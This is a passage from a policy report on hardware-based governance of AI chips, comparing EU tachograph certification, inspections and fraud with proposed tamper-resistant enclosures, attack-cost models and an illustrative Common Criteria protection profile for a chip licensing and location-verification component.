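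The EU required existing trucks that operate outside their country of registration to have the second version of the smart tachograph by the end of 2024, or by August 2025 if they already had the first. A workshop can replace a tachograph without replacing the truck, but a root of trust built into an AI chip stays there for the life of the chip.

### The certified parts

A tachograph has a vehicle unit in the cab, which stores the records, and a motion sensor, usually on the gearbox, which sends the vehicle unit data on the truck's movement. Each driver inserts a personal smart card that carries a copy of their recent hours. Companies, police and workshops have their own cards, which unlock different functions. Calibrating the device, for instance, requires a workshop card.

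A manufacturer needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new tachograph model, and its application must include three certificates. A certification body certifies the security of the vehicle unit, sensor and cards. The national authority certifies that the device functions correctly, and a single laboratory working for the European Commission checks that it works with other makers' products. AI chips would need a similar division of certification, with a separate functional test for the meter and throttle.

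The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, wrote the protection profile for the vehicle unit, *Digital Tachograph* (2017). Germany's BSI (2021) certified the current version, which requires EAL4 with more detailed testing and AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade of attack resistance. The motion sensor on a truck's gearbox needs the same level, according to *Scheme Note 20 Security Evaluation and Certification of Digital Tachograph Sensors* from FMV, the Swedish agency that runs CSEC. Both devices therefore have to meet the same AVA_VAN grade as Google's H1D3.

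FMV also charges for 16 hours of work to check that the manufacturer's security target covers everything the regulation requires. This is a cheap way to catch omissions, and a regulator of AI chips could require the same check.

New software can mean a new certificate, as it did for the H1D3. sec-certs lists a 2018 certificate for release 4.0 of a vehicle unit from the German manufacturer Continental and a separate 2020 certificate for release 4.0e. Manufacturers must tell the approval authority about any change to hardware or software before making it, and the authority decides whether the certificates need updating.

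The law also requires testing after approval. Manufacturers must look for new vulnerabilities at least every two years, and the certification body must confirm that people with "publicly available knowledge" cannot exploit the known ones. That describes a much weaker attacker than AVA_VAN.5 does, so a device could pass these later tests even if a skilled team could defeat it. If a serious flaw appears, the authority can withdraw the model's approval. That could be hard in practice, since only two companies made approved motion sensors in 2011. A regulator that depended on one dominant chipmaker would have even less choice.

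### How companies and drivers cheat

The Commission's impact assessment draws on Joint Research Centre studies of the first digital tachographs. Some people cheated by altering the motion sensor's electronics, changing its signal on the way to the vehicle unit, or keeping the sensor from registering that the truck was moving. Others used someone else's driver card without tampering with the equipment. Police associations told the Commission informally that card misuse made up about 40% of tachograph fraud and interference with the sensor about 30%.

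The law already required these devices to have a security certificate under ITSEC, a European standard that preceded Common Criteria. A certified vehicle unit can protect a record from later changes, but the record is still false if the sensor supplied false data. A signed workload count is likewise false if the meter was wrong. Testing the cards' security would not have prevented the borrowing either, because the borrowed cards were genuine.

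### Measured rates of manipulation

Published rates of manipulation differ by a factor of more than 150. The lowest come from two operations by ROADPOL (2021), a network of European traffic police. The highest comes from German checks reported in *HGVs* (2016), an article by ETSC, a European road safety organisation. The Commission's assessment gives an older figure for the EU as a whole.

| Checks | Vehicles or checks | Finding | Rate |
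|---|---|---|---|
| EU roadside checks, 2007–2008 | 9 million checks | About 300,000 tachograph offences, including misuse | About 3% |
| German checks of tachograph records, 2015 | About 22,000 trucks | Signs of manipulation on 5,533 | 25% |
| ROADPOL, October 2020 | 206,304 trucks | 321 cases of manipulation | 0.16% |
| ROADPOL, February 2021 | 240,924 trucks and 88,505 buses | 796 cases of manipulation | 0.24% |

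Much of the difference probably comes from how closely officers checked the tachographs. The German officers were specifically examining tachograph records, perhaps on trucks they already suspected, whereas ROADPOL's operations also covered speeding, seat belts, loads and technical defects. ROADPOL concluded that manipulation was increasing, but its two operations might have differed in other ways, such as which countries took part.

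National figures are hard to compare too. According to a European Parliament summary of an earlier Commission report, five countries reported more than two-thirds of all offences detected in the EU, while some countries that checked many working days found very few. None of these rates is a reliable estimate for the whole fleet, and a low rate may mean that officers missed well-hidden devices.

It is also unclear how much the digital tachograph reduced cheating. Police and trucking companies widely believed that it was harder to manipulate than the paper version, but the Commission had little quantitative evidence for this.

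### Changes to the standard

In December 2009 the Commission required sensors to be more resistant to magnetic fields and tachographs to compare the sensor's data with an independent source, such as satellite positioning. A cheat then had to falsify both measurements consistently, or the tachograph would record the conflict.

The Joint Research Centre warned in 2010 that the law required particular encryption methods but had no procedure for replacing them as code-breaking improved. Some were already too weak for the certification level that the law required, so a manufacturer that followed the rules exactly might have been unable to certify a new device. Baldini, Sportiello and colleagues (2018) describe the new security measures in the smart tachograph. Legislators writing rules for AI chips could avoid locking in outdated encryption by specifying the level of protection and leaving the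 choice of algorithms to a technical body.

### Workshops, seals and inspections

Only approved workshops and vehicle manufacturers may install or repair a tachograph. Workshops calibrate it and inspect it at least once every two years. They look for broken seals, manipulation devices and traces of earlier ones. They also measure the tyres, because the wrong tyre size would distort the recorded distance.

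The workshops have been a weak point. An estimated 30% of those that serviced the older paper tachographs had been involved in fraud, and authorities tried to exclude them when approving workshops for the digital version. Some trucking companies also had their own workshops. The current law requires governments to guard against such conflicts of interest, audit every workshop at least every two years, and make unannounced technical audits of at least 10% each year. Dutch inspectors checked more directly by turning up at random just after a workshop had calibrated a tachograph and having it repeat the work.

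Anyone allowed to open an AI chip's protected enclosure for repairs would need similar supervision. A data centre's own technicians would be a poor choice for the same reason that a trucking company's own workshop is a poor choice for tachographs.

Seals on the tachograph's parts and vulnerable connections provide evidence of tampering. In 2010 Europe had no minimum standard for these seals, some were easy to forge, and anyone could buy fakes online. Some police officers did not know which parts needed a seal, so companies sealed parts unnecessarily to avoid fines. Each seal must now carry the workshop's mark, and a workshop must replace a broken seal within seven days. A regulator planning to put seals on AI hardware would have to set a standard for them and train the people who inspect them.

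### Roadside checks

EU countries must check at least 3% of the days that drivers work. In 2021 and 2022 they checked 4.7% on average, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), but six countries fell short of the minimum. Police stopped about 3.6 million vehicles over the two years, down from 4.1 million in the previous two.

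Some of these checks could not have caught a skilled cheat. Copying the data from a vehicle unit took 15 to 60 minutes in 2011, which is why many officers read only the driver's card, which holds less information. Of the roughly 60,000 officers involved in checks in 2021 and 2022, only about 17,000 were trained to analyse digital tachographs, 3,000 fewer than in the previous two years. The number of devices for analysing the data fell from 13,067 to 8,336.

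The smart tachograph helps police decide which trucks to stop. As a truck drives past, police equipment can use a short-range radio link to read recent warning signs from its tachograph, such as an attempted security breach, a power interruption or a conflict in the motion data. *Proof of Concept (PoC) of the remote interrogation for the smart tachograph* describes a trial of this link. The law forbids automatic fines based on these data, so an officer has to stop the truck and check. The same rule would make sense for AI chips, since a network fault could make an honest owner's chip miss a location challenge.

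An officer who suspects fraud can send the truck to a workshop and keep any manipulation device as evidence. The Joint Research Centre described French cases in which police found signs of fraud at night but no workshop could examine the truck until morning. Unless police immobilised the truck, the driver had all night to remove the evidence. Inspectors who gave a data centre a day's notice would also give its operator time to remove evidence.

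### Making cheating unprofitable

The Commission's impact assessment uses a model by the economist Gary Becker to explain how these measures work together. Suppose cheating is worth $u$ to a company and costs $c$ to arrange, the authorities catch the company with probability $p$, and the penalty is $P$. The expected gain is

$$(1-p)u - pP - c,$$

so cheating stops paying once

$$p > \frac{u-c}{u+P}.$$

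Certification mainly raises $c$, while inspections raise $p$, so secure hardware and frequent inspections can partly substitute for each other. However, businesses have sold ready-made devices for manipulating tachographs, so many customers can share the cost of developing an attack. EU law now bans making, advertising or selling these devices.

When the Commission compared penalties in 2009, fines for the most serious offences ranged from about €58 in Malta to €5,000 or more in Austria, Cyprus, Germany and Ireland. If undetected cheating were worth €5,000 and cost €1,000 to arrange, a €5,000 fine would deter it only if the chance of getting caught exceeded 40%. With a €58 fine, the chance would have to exceed 79%. If undetected cheating were worth €100,000, even the €5,000 fine would require a 94% chance.

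The last case is closer to the situation with AI chips. About 80% of trucking companies have fewer than ten employees, and a few extra hours of driving are worth relatively little. A large AI company could gain far more by evading a limit and could hire better engineers to do it.

### Comparing location checks on trucks and chips

A tachograph calculates its position from satellite signals and stores the result until someone reads it. In location verification, the landmark times the chip's reply, so the regulator relies less on measurements made by the chip. Location verification is the stronger design as long as the chip's key stays secret. The tachograph's advantage is that police can compare its recorded positions with the motion sensor's data. A chip in a data centre has no equivalent second measurement, so the regulator would have to compare its replies with shipping records or inspection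 results.

The EU also limits what the tachograph reveals. The device may permanently store only the positions the law requires, and police must normally delete the results of a remote query within three hours. A location mechanism for AI chips could be even less intrusive, because enforcing export rules requires knowing only which country a chip is in.

The biggest difference between a tachograph and an AI chip is the state's access to the device. A truck has to use public roads, where police can stop it without asking the owner. An AI chip can stay in a private building for as long as it is used, and a chip smuggled abroad may be in a country where the regulator has no authority. Audits like those the Chip Security Act would allow could give the state access to some data centres, but probably not to the ones smugglers use.

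Data centres are in one respect easier to inspect than trucks, which European police have to find across a continent. Thousands of chips sit in the same building, so a small team with permission to enter could examine a large sample in a few days.

Since June 2010, a treaty on road transport has also required 22 countries outside the EU, in Europe and the former Soviet Union, to fit digital tachographs to new trucks used for international journeys. Those countries wanted their trucks to be able to cross borders. An agreement on AI chips between rival states would have to offer a similar benefit, perhaps continued access to advanced chips, to give each side a reason to accept inspections.

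## Sealing an AI accelerator against its owner

A workshop inspects a truck's tachograph at least once every two years, but an AI chip in a private or foreign data centre might go its whole working life without an inspection. The hardware around the chip would therefore have to protect a governance mechanism unattended. Payment terminals protect themselves with a sensor mesh and a battery, but an AI accelerator (the chip with its memory and circuit board) runs much hotter than a terminal, exchanges far more data and fails often enough to need repairs.

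### Heat, data and repairs

The B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, gives off up to 1,200 watts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two ways to get that much heat out of a sealed enclosure. The wall can run between the chip and its cooler, but then it must be very thin and conduct heat well. Or the wall can surround the cooler too, so air or liquid has to carry the heat through it. For air cooling, the paper suggests metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, with radio waves inside to detect any change in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop could carry heat to the wall and pass it to a second loop outside. A laboratory would have to attack such designs on a chip running at full load, because the heat could affect the sensors.

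Laboratories have little experience to draw on. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, and that nobody has tested the existing tamper protections extensively on AI chips.

The owner can also read or alter any data that crosses the enclosure wall unencrypted. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs and 128 with the rest of the computer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take work equal to about 11% of the chip's computing capacity, compared with 3% for the links between GPUs and 0.5% for the link to the rest of the computer. It therefore makes sense to put the memory inside the enclosure. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts the links among its 72 GPUs and 36 central processors. But encrypted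 links do not protect a key from someone who opens the chip that holds it.

Repairs may be harder to accommodate. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. Suppose a sealed rack holds 72 chips and each has a 5% chance of failing during its working life. On average 3.6 would fail, and the chance that all of them survive is $0.95^{72}$, or about 2.5%. If nobody may open the rack, the maker has to install spares and design the system to work around failed chips. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between other chips.

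Batteries could power the sensors while the chip is unplugged, as they do in payment terminals. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest powering them continuously during shipping, much as some goods are kept refrigerated in transit. A physically unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery. It derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations, here in the electrical properties of the enclosure wall. Drilling through the wall changes those properties, so the device can no longer reconstruct the key.

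However, deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip, so the enclosure would still need active sensors during use. Losing the key disables the chip only if the key unlocks something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner who obtained that firmware once, perhaps from a dishonest employee of the manufacturer, could unlock every chip.

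### A guarantee processor inside the enclosure

Petrie and Aarne propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which puts a small "guarantee processor" inside the enclosure with the accelerator. In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through this processor on their way in or out. It checks them against agreed rules and signs a certificate if the chip has complied, without revealing the owner's model or data. It can also block work that breaks a rule.

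A TPM has to rely on what the rest of the computer reports, but a guarantee processor could check results by recalculating a random sample of them. Petrie and Aarne want it to be powerful enough to redo the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip. They would publish the design so that outsiders could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

If the sensors detect a break-in, the enclosure erases the keys and can also destroy the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues suggest blowing many microscopic fuses on the chip, which requires changing the chip's design. A capacitor that sends a damaging surge through the chip would be easier to add to existing hardware.

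Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add the guarantee processor's functions:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it into the chip or board | The owner has most difficulty altering signals that stay inside the chip | The chipmaker must do much of the work, and existing chips cannot have it | 3.7 to 7.9 years until such chips displace older ones in frontier AI development |
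| Retrofit a separate part | Other companies could make it and adapt it to several accelerators | The owner can more easily separate it from the accelerator | 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward |
| Change the firmware | It works on existing chips | It relies on the chip's existing physical protection, and the manufacturer must sign it | 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward |
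| Add software to the host computer | It is the quickest to deploy | It can record what ran but cannot stop the owner from running something else | Near term |

Their preferred retrofit is the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the wider data-centre network. Data centres can already swap this part for another maker's, as Amazon does. But some traffic between GPUs in the same rack bypasses the controller, so the guarantee processor would also have to read the accelerator's memory, and a skilled owner might be able to falsify those readings.

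Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major outside effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. They allow 2 to 10 person-years for the enclosure, 12 to 44 for the guarantee processor and at least 38 for the software that records and checks workloads. The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. The enclosure in this plan only provides tamper evidence. They suggest that an enclosure able to resist a state acting openly might need its own project, perhaps run by a government with access to classified research.

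An essay from IFP, an American think tank, proposes spending about $30 million over three years on a similar system. The system's enclosure would also disable the chip after a break-in, so the budget looks optimistic. But the money would pay only for a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and the industry would have to finish the product.

### Prototypes and tests

In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described a prototype being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet their full security requirements. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still describes complete on-chip governance functions as unavailable for most hardware.

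Published experiments from 2026 have concentrated on measurement. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used an Nvidia H200 fitted with sensors to study whether physical signals reveal what a GPU is doing. The power recordings listed with the paper include 930 genuine samples and 680 in which someone tried to deceive the observer. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also used an H200, to study the related case of an owner who hides periods of training within work declared as serving users. A regulator could use such readings to cross-check a guarantee processor, but the sensor would also need an enclosure to prevent the owner from tampering with it.

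*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) describes a method that identifies each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a key that an owner might copy. The method correctly recognised up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. Recognising a few chips whose owners cooperate is much easier than recognising one chip among thousands when its owner is trying to make it pass for another. Even a genuine fingerprint would not show that the chip's meter or throttle still worked.

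### Who the attacker is

Many confidential-computing products protect data from a cloud operator's software but not from an operator who physically attacks the hardware. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated tampering. Researchers confirmed this weakness that year with physical attacks on protections from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). Cloud companies can partly compensate with guards and locked rooms, but these don't protect a governance mechanism from the chip's owner, who employs the guards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using these products for governance still requires research and development.

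Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats a domestic regulator to involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone involved might report it. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which involved dozens of people. A state might assign hundreds of specialists to breaking a treaty secretly, or thousands to breaking it openly.

On the smart-card scale, an attack that takes five months gets the same points for time as one that takes five years, and a €300,000 tool scores the same as a €300 million laboratory. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design meant to withstand a secret project with $1 billion to spend, and treats a state as a harder case. At $300,000 per person per year, that project could employ 500 specialists for three years and have $550 million left. Their 1,500 person-years of work would be 6,000 times the three person-months that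 ENISA expects for testing a new smart-card chip.

### One chip or ten thousand

Stealing an AI model might require breaking into only one accelerator, whereas training a large model on unlicensed chips means defeating thousands. If an attack costs $F$ to develop and then $c$ for each chip, defeating $n$ chips costs

$$C(n) = F + cn.$$

The cost per chip depends partly on how many chips the attacker ruins. Suppose each attempt costs $a$ and succeeds with probability $s$, and a failure destroys a chip worth $v$. The attacker needs $1/s$ attempts for each success on average, so

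$$c = \frac{a + (1-s)v}{s}.$$

Take an invented physical attack that costs $5 million to develop. Each attempt costs $5,000 and works four times in five on a chip worth $30,000, which makes $c$ equal to $13,750. Compare it with a firmware flaw that costs $50 million to find but only $10 per chip to exploit:

| Chips defeated | Physical attack, total | Per chip | Firmware flaw, total | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
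| 1 | $5.01 million | $5.01 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 1,000 | $18.75 million | $18,750 | $50.01 million | $50,010 |
| 10,000 | $142.5 million | $14,250 | $50.1 million | $5,010 |
| 100,000 | $1.38 billion | $13,800 | $51 million | $510 |

The physical attack is cheaper for one chip, but exploiting the firmware flaw is cheaper beyond about 3,300 chips. A laboratory that measured only the cost of the first successful attack would rank the two in the wrong order for a large data centre.

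Suppose developing an attack costs $F$, applying it costs $c$ per chip, and evasion is worth $g$ per chip. Attacking $n$ chips is profitable when $n(g-c) > F$, so a high $F$ deters small owners but not large ones. If $c$ is higher than $g$, the attack loses money however many chips the owner has. A state might attack anyway, because it may value the chips for military reasons or have no legal way to buy more.

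The goal of Petrie's $1 billion project is to unlock at least 10,000 chips. If developing the attack cost $100 million, unlocking each chip would have to cost more than $90,000 for the project to run out of money before reaching that goal. An enclosure that costs $90,000 to break into just about meets that threshold if it holds one chip. If it holds 72, the cost falls to $1,250 per chip, so the large enclosures that are easiest to build are also the cheapest to attack per chip.

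Petrie tries to make each chip harder to tamper with by spreading thousands of small "security blocks" through the accelerator. Each block controls an essential part of the calculation and stops it unless the block has recently received a valid licence. An owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy only about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip.

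In the main version, the blocks store only a public key, so there is no secret for the owner to extract. This design suits licensing better than location verification, because location verification needs a private key on the chip. If every block had the same logical flaw, an attacker who found it could defeat them all, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs. The proposal has not been implemented, and nobody has measured how much the blocks would add to the cost of a real attack.

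Time also limits an attack. If altering a chip takes three days at a workstation, 100 workstations need 300 days to alter 10,000 chips, which is a large part of a chip's three-year working life. A state could shorten this by buying more workstations, unless the tools or skilled operators are scarce.

### Inspections or self-destruction

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what chips have done. Tamper evidence probably needs no battery or destructive circuit, and data centres already have cameras. Some older seals are easy to defeat, but an owner would have to defeat thousands of them without making a mistake that an inspector might notice.

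If an owner has altered a tenth of the chips and inspectors recognise tampering only half the time, checking 60 chips at random gives them about a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip. Inspections are therefore effective even with mediocre seals, as long as cheating requires altering many chips. They are much weaker against an owner who needs to alter only a few and can report those as lost.

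Inspectors could also monitor the data centre instead of each chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on the cables into a data centre that record a hash of all the traffic. Inspectors could later require the owner to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. Technicians could repair accelerators freely. The team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The scheme aims to stop an owner from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, not to prevent the work itself. It also depends on physical monitoring to ensure that no other connection exists. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI safety research group MIRI, concerns ways to close such hidden routes.

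Inspections don't help with smuggled chips, which inspectors cannot find, or with a state that expels the inspectors. Routine inspections may also come too late, since a 54-day training run like Llama 3's could begin and end between quarterly visits. In these cases the chip has to disable itself before the owner can defeat its governance mechanism.

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but cannot estimate the cost per device. Tamper response is therefore a poor basis for a permanent guarantee against a state, although it could still delay one. If a state expelled inspectors and then needed six months to unlock its chips, other countries would have that long to respond. For companies that a regulator can inspect, tamper evidence is the better place to start, because it is cheaper to build and a false alarm leads to a visit instead of a destroyed accelerator.

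## Drafting a protection profile for an AI chip governance mechanism

A laboratory can test a sealed AI accelerator only against written requirements. Under Common Criteria, these would normally go into a protection profile. A brief web search found no published or draft profile for AI accelerators, although a working group could be preparing one privately.

Two documents come close to a protection profile for an AI chip governance mechanism. Eurosmart, the trade association of Europe's digital security industry, drafted the *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2021) for a secure block inside a larger chip. An AI chip would probably house its root of trust in such a block. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for attestation results when an Intel processor and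 an Nvidia GPU work together in Microsoft's cloud. A regulator's server could use that format, but the document does not set requirements for how well the GPU protects its signing key.

### The parts of a profile

A protection profile first defines the security problem by listing the assets that need protection, the threats to them, the policies the product must follow and the assumptions its designers may make. It then sets a security objective for each threat and requirements for each objective. Most of the requirements come from a standard catalogue in Common Criteria.

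Assumptions, by contrast, become objectives for the product's surroundings, which a laboratory evaluating the product does not test. If the drafters assume that the owner is honest, the evaluation will exclude attacks by the owner, and a product vulnerable to them can still pass. A second laboratory usually evaluates the profile itself, but it mainly checks that the requirements are complete and follow from the stated problem, so it might not object if the drafters chose the wrong attacker.

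### Three existing profiles

Three published profiles are useful models for an AI chip:

| Profile | What it covers | Current version | Resistance to physical attack (FPT_PHP.3) | Main gap for a governance mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security chip (BSI-CC-PP-0084) | A chip with its own processor, memory and security circuits | 2.0, December 2025 | Always required | Leaves out the application that would check licences |
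| Dedicated security component | Hardware and firmware that look after keys for a larger device | 2.1, November 2025 | Always required | Asks for only the lowest grade of vulnerability analysis |
| General-purpose computing platform | The hardware and firmware of a server, PC, laptop or tablet | 2.0, April 2026 | Required only for some uses | Assumes a trustworthy administrator |

The security chip profile, Eurosmart's *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (2025), updates the smart-card chip profile behind Google's H1D3. It assumes only that everyone who handles the chip between the factory and the customer does so securely, and that the software running on the chip treats keys properly. Neither assumption depends on the customer's honesty, because Eurosmart recognises that nobody can normally control a passport or bank card once it is in use.

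DSC-iTC is an international technical community whose members include device makers, laboratories and government certification schemes. Its *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025) lets a vendor evaluate the component once and reuse the evidence for every device that contains it. The profile requires resistance to physical attacks and deliberately induced faults, but evaluators assess that resistance only at AVA_VAN.1. The community's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2024) tells evaluators to consider publicly known flaws, ideas of their own and the results of automated tools. This evaluation is much less demanding than the AVA_VAN.5 evaluation of a security chip, even though both profiles include FPT_PHP.3.

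The third document, NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), comes from the US Common Criteria scheme. It lists graphics processors as possible components of a platform. One of its use cases, a server in a physically secure data centre, adds audit logs and administrator authentication but no physical protection, because the building is supposed to provide it. Another server use case adds FPT_PHP.3 and FPT_PHP.2, which requires the platform to notify someone of tampering.

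The physically secure use case is a poor fit for an AI data centre, because the locks would not keep out the owner. Even the stricter use case assumes that administrators are trustworthy. NIAP states that the platform is "not expected to be capable of defending against a malicious administrator". That assumption is reasonable for a company protecting its own servers, but it excludes the main attacker that a governance mechanism would face.

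### An illustrative profile: the boundary

The profile below is an illustration written for this report, and no laboratory or standards body has reviewed it. It covers a "governance component" that proves an AI chip's identity, answers location challenges and lets the chip run at full speed only while it holds a valid licence.

The boundary encloses the component's processor, memory and firmware, as well as the meter, the throttle and the connections between them. The host server, the licence issuer's computers and the landmarks that time the chip's replies are outside.

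The hardest decision is whether the evaluation should include the accelerator's data path, the circuits that move data and perform the AI calculations. Leaving it out keeps the evaluation small and lets the chipmaker redesign those circuits each year with less new testing. But an owner might find a way to run the circuits at full speed without going through the throttle, and evaluators who didn't examine the data path could miss it. Including the whole data path would cover this attack, but the laboratory would then have to examine an entire accelerator.

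The example excludes the data path but includes the point where the data path depends on the throttle. The vendor must show that the calculating circuits cannot run at full speed without a signal from the throttle, and the evaluators must try to break that dependence. A profile for verified workload reporting would have to draw a wider boundary, because the reporting component would need reliable information about the calculations themselves.

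A chipmaker could also have different parts of a chip evaluated to different depths. Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) announces add-on modules that require a higher assurance level for selected functions, such as loading software, than for the rest of a security chip. An AI chip's governance component could similarly meet AVA_VAN.5 while the data path was evaluated less rigorously.

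### Assets and attackers

The illustrative profile protects five assets:

- the private key that identifies the chip
- the rules the chip enforces and the public keys it uses to check them
- the number of the latest licence and the remaining allowance
- the correct operation of the meter and throttle
- the owner's data and AI models

Eurosmart's security chip profile treats tampering with the chip as "only a means to threaten user data". That makes sense for a bank card, but an AI chip's owner who disables the throttle has succeeded even if every secret remains safe. A protection profile for an AI chip therefore has to treat the throttle itself as an asset.

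The main attacker is the owner, who has administrator access, a private laboratory and thousands of identical chips. A second attacker is an outsider who wants to shut down the owner's chips, perhaps a competitor or a hostile government. The profile must also treat the regulator, the licence issuer and the chipmaker as possible attackers, since any of them might use the component to spy on the owner. Without protection against them, owners would have good reason to oppose the mechanism.

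### Removing the trusted owner

NIAP's platform profile makes nine assumptions, and five of them rely on the owner or people working at the owner's site. The illustration replaces each of the five with a requirement or a tougher test:

| NIAP's assumption | Replacement for an AI chip |
|---|---|
| Administrators configure the platform correctly | The mechanism is on when the chip leaves the factory, and no setting turns it off |
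| The site gives the platform suitable physical protection | FPT_PHP.3 applies to every chip, wherever the owner installs it |
| Administrators install updates | The issuer stops renewing licences for outdated firmware, and the chip cannot return to an older version |
| Administrators act in the organisation's interest | Evaluators test every administrator command as a possible attack |
| People with physical access do not try to subvert the platform | Evaluators assume that the attacker has unlimited private access |

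Some requirements can stay if the notification goes to a different recipient. Under FPT_PHP.2, a Common Criteria protection profile can specify whom a device notifies of physical tampering. Alerting only the data centre's administrator would be useless here, so the notification must go to the regulator. Because the owner could block an alarm, the regulator should also treat a prolonged silence as a warning.

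Audit logs have a similar weakness. NIAP allows an administrator to delete records, and a platform overwrites the oldest ones when its storage is full. An owner could use either to remove evidence of an attack. The illustration therefore requires the component to keep a signed count of security events, which nobody can reset, so that a gap in the log would be visible. A factory reset, which DSC-iTC includes in its profile, must not erase this count or the chip's identity.

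NIAP's other four assumptions concern the manufacturer and its supply chain. For example, because nobody can verify that a platform's roots of trust contain no malicious functions, NIAP assumes that they contain none. A domestic regulator might accept that about Nvidia, but a rival state probably would not. The illustration keeps these assumptions and adds that the licence issuer protects its signing key and that the landmarks' clocks and locations are accurate. An agreement between rival states would need independent checks of the design and of finished chips to support these assumptions.

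### From threats to requirements

The table traces five threats to objectives and to requirements in the Common Criteria catalogue:

| Threat | Objective | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The owner opens the package to read the key or alter the throttle | Resist the attack without releasing the key or the throttle | FPT_PHP.3, resistance to physical attack |
| The owner changes the voltage, clock or temperature to make a licence check go wrong | Detect unsafe conditions and enter a safe state | FPT_FLS.1, failure with preservation of a secure state |
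| The owner reuses an expired licence | Accept each licence only once | FPT_RPL.1, replay detection |
| Another device impersonates the chip in a location check | Prove the chip's identity with its own private key | FIA_API.1, authentication proof of identity |
| A regulator or chipmaker uses the component to obtain the owner's data | Release only information on a published list | FDP_IFC.1, subset information flow control |

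The requirements depend on one another. For instance, FIA_API.1 can show that a reply came from the right key, but only FPT_PHP.3 gives the regulator a reason to believe that the key is still in the original chip.

Chipmakers also build test functions into their products to find manufacturing faults. An owner who could reactivate them might be able to turn off the throttle. The illustration copies two requirements from Eurosmart, FMT_LIM.1 and FMT_LIM.2, which limit what these functions can do and whether anyone can use them after delivery. A manufacturer might comply by blowing a fuse that permanently disables the test functions.

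Policies are rules that do not respond to a particular threat. NIAP's profile has none, while Eurosmart's requires every chip to carry a unique identification. The illustration keeps Eurosmart's rule and adds two more. The chipmaker must enter each chip in the regulator's register before selling it, and the regulator must publish any change to the rules before the chip enforces it.

### Requirements missing from the catalogue

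The catalogue has a requirement for limiting how much of a resource someone can use over a given period, FRU_RSA.1, which could describe a licence's allowance. It has no obvious requirement for answering a location challenge quickly. Profile authors can write a new requirement in such cases. Eurosmart did this for storing a chip's identification data because the standard requirement was too broad.

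The chip's own processing time affects the calculated distance. If the chip takes $t_p$ to prepare its reply, the distance limit grows by

$$\Delta d = \frac{c\,t_p}{2}.$$

Each millisecond of delay in the reply means the chip could be 150 kilometres farther away. A security chip that took a tenth of a second to sign its reply would raise that to 15,000 kilometres, which would make the result useless for enforcing export rules. The regulator could subtract the normal processing time, but an owner who found a way to sign faster could then move the chip farther away without detection.

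A better method separates the timed reply from the signature. The chip immediately returns a short value that depends on the challenge and a secret, then signs a record of the exchange. The new requirement would set a maximum time for the immediate reply, and the laboratory would measure the reply time across the chip's full range of voltages and temperatures.

### When a check fails

FPT_FLS.1 requires a secure state but does not define it. Eurosmart leaves the definition to each vendor's security target, and for a bank card a simple reset may be enough. NIAP lets vendors choose whether the platform continues, halts, shuts down or starts a recovery process when a firmware update fails. The platform can do this automatically, under a policy set by the administrator or at a user's direction.

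That freedom would be risky for a governance mechanism, because a chipmaker's customers would prefer the chip to continue at full speed. The illustration sets the response to each type of failure in the profile itself:

- After an abnormal voltage or temperature reading, the component resets and checks the licence again.
- When a licence expires, the chip slows down but stays fast enough for the owner to save work and install a new licence.
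- If a firmware update fails its signature check, the chip keeps the old version, which runs at full speed only until the current licence expires.
- After a confirmed physical attack, the component erases its key and the chip stays slow until the manufacturer replaces it.

The length of a licence determines how badly a failure of the issuer's system affects an honest owner. Suppose a licence lasts $V$ days and the owner renews it every $r$ days. Even if the system fails just before a renewal, the chip can run at full speed for another $V-r$ days. An owner who stops cooperating right after a renewal can run the chip at full speed for $V$ days.

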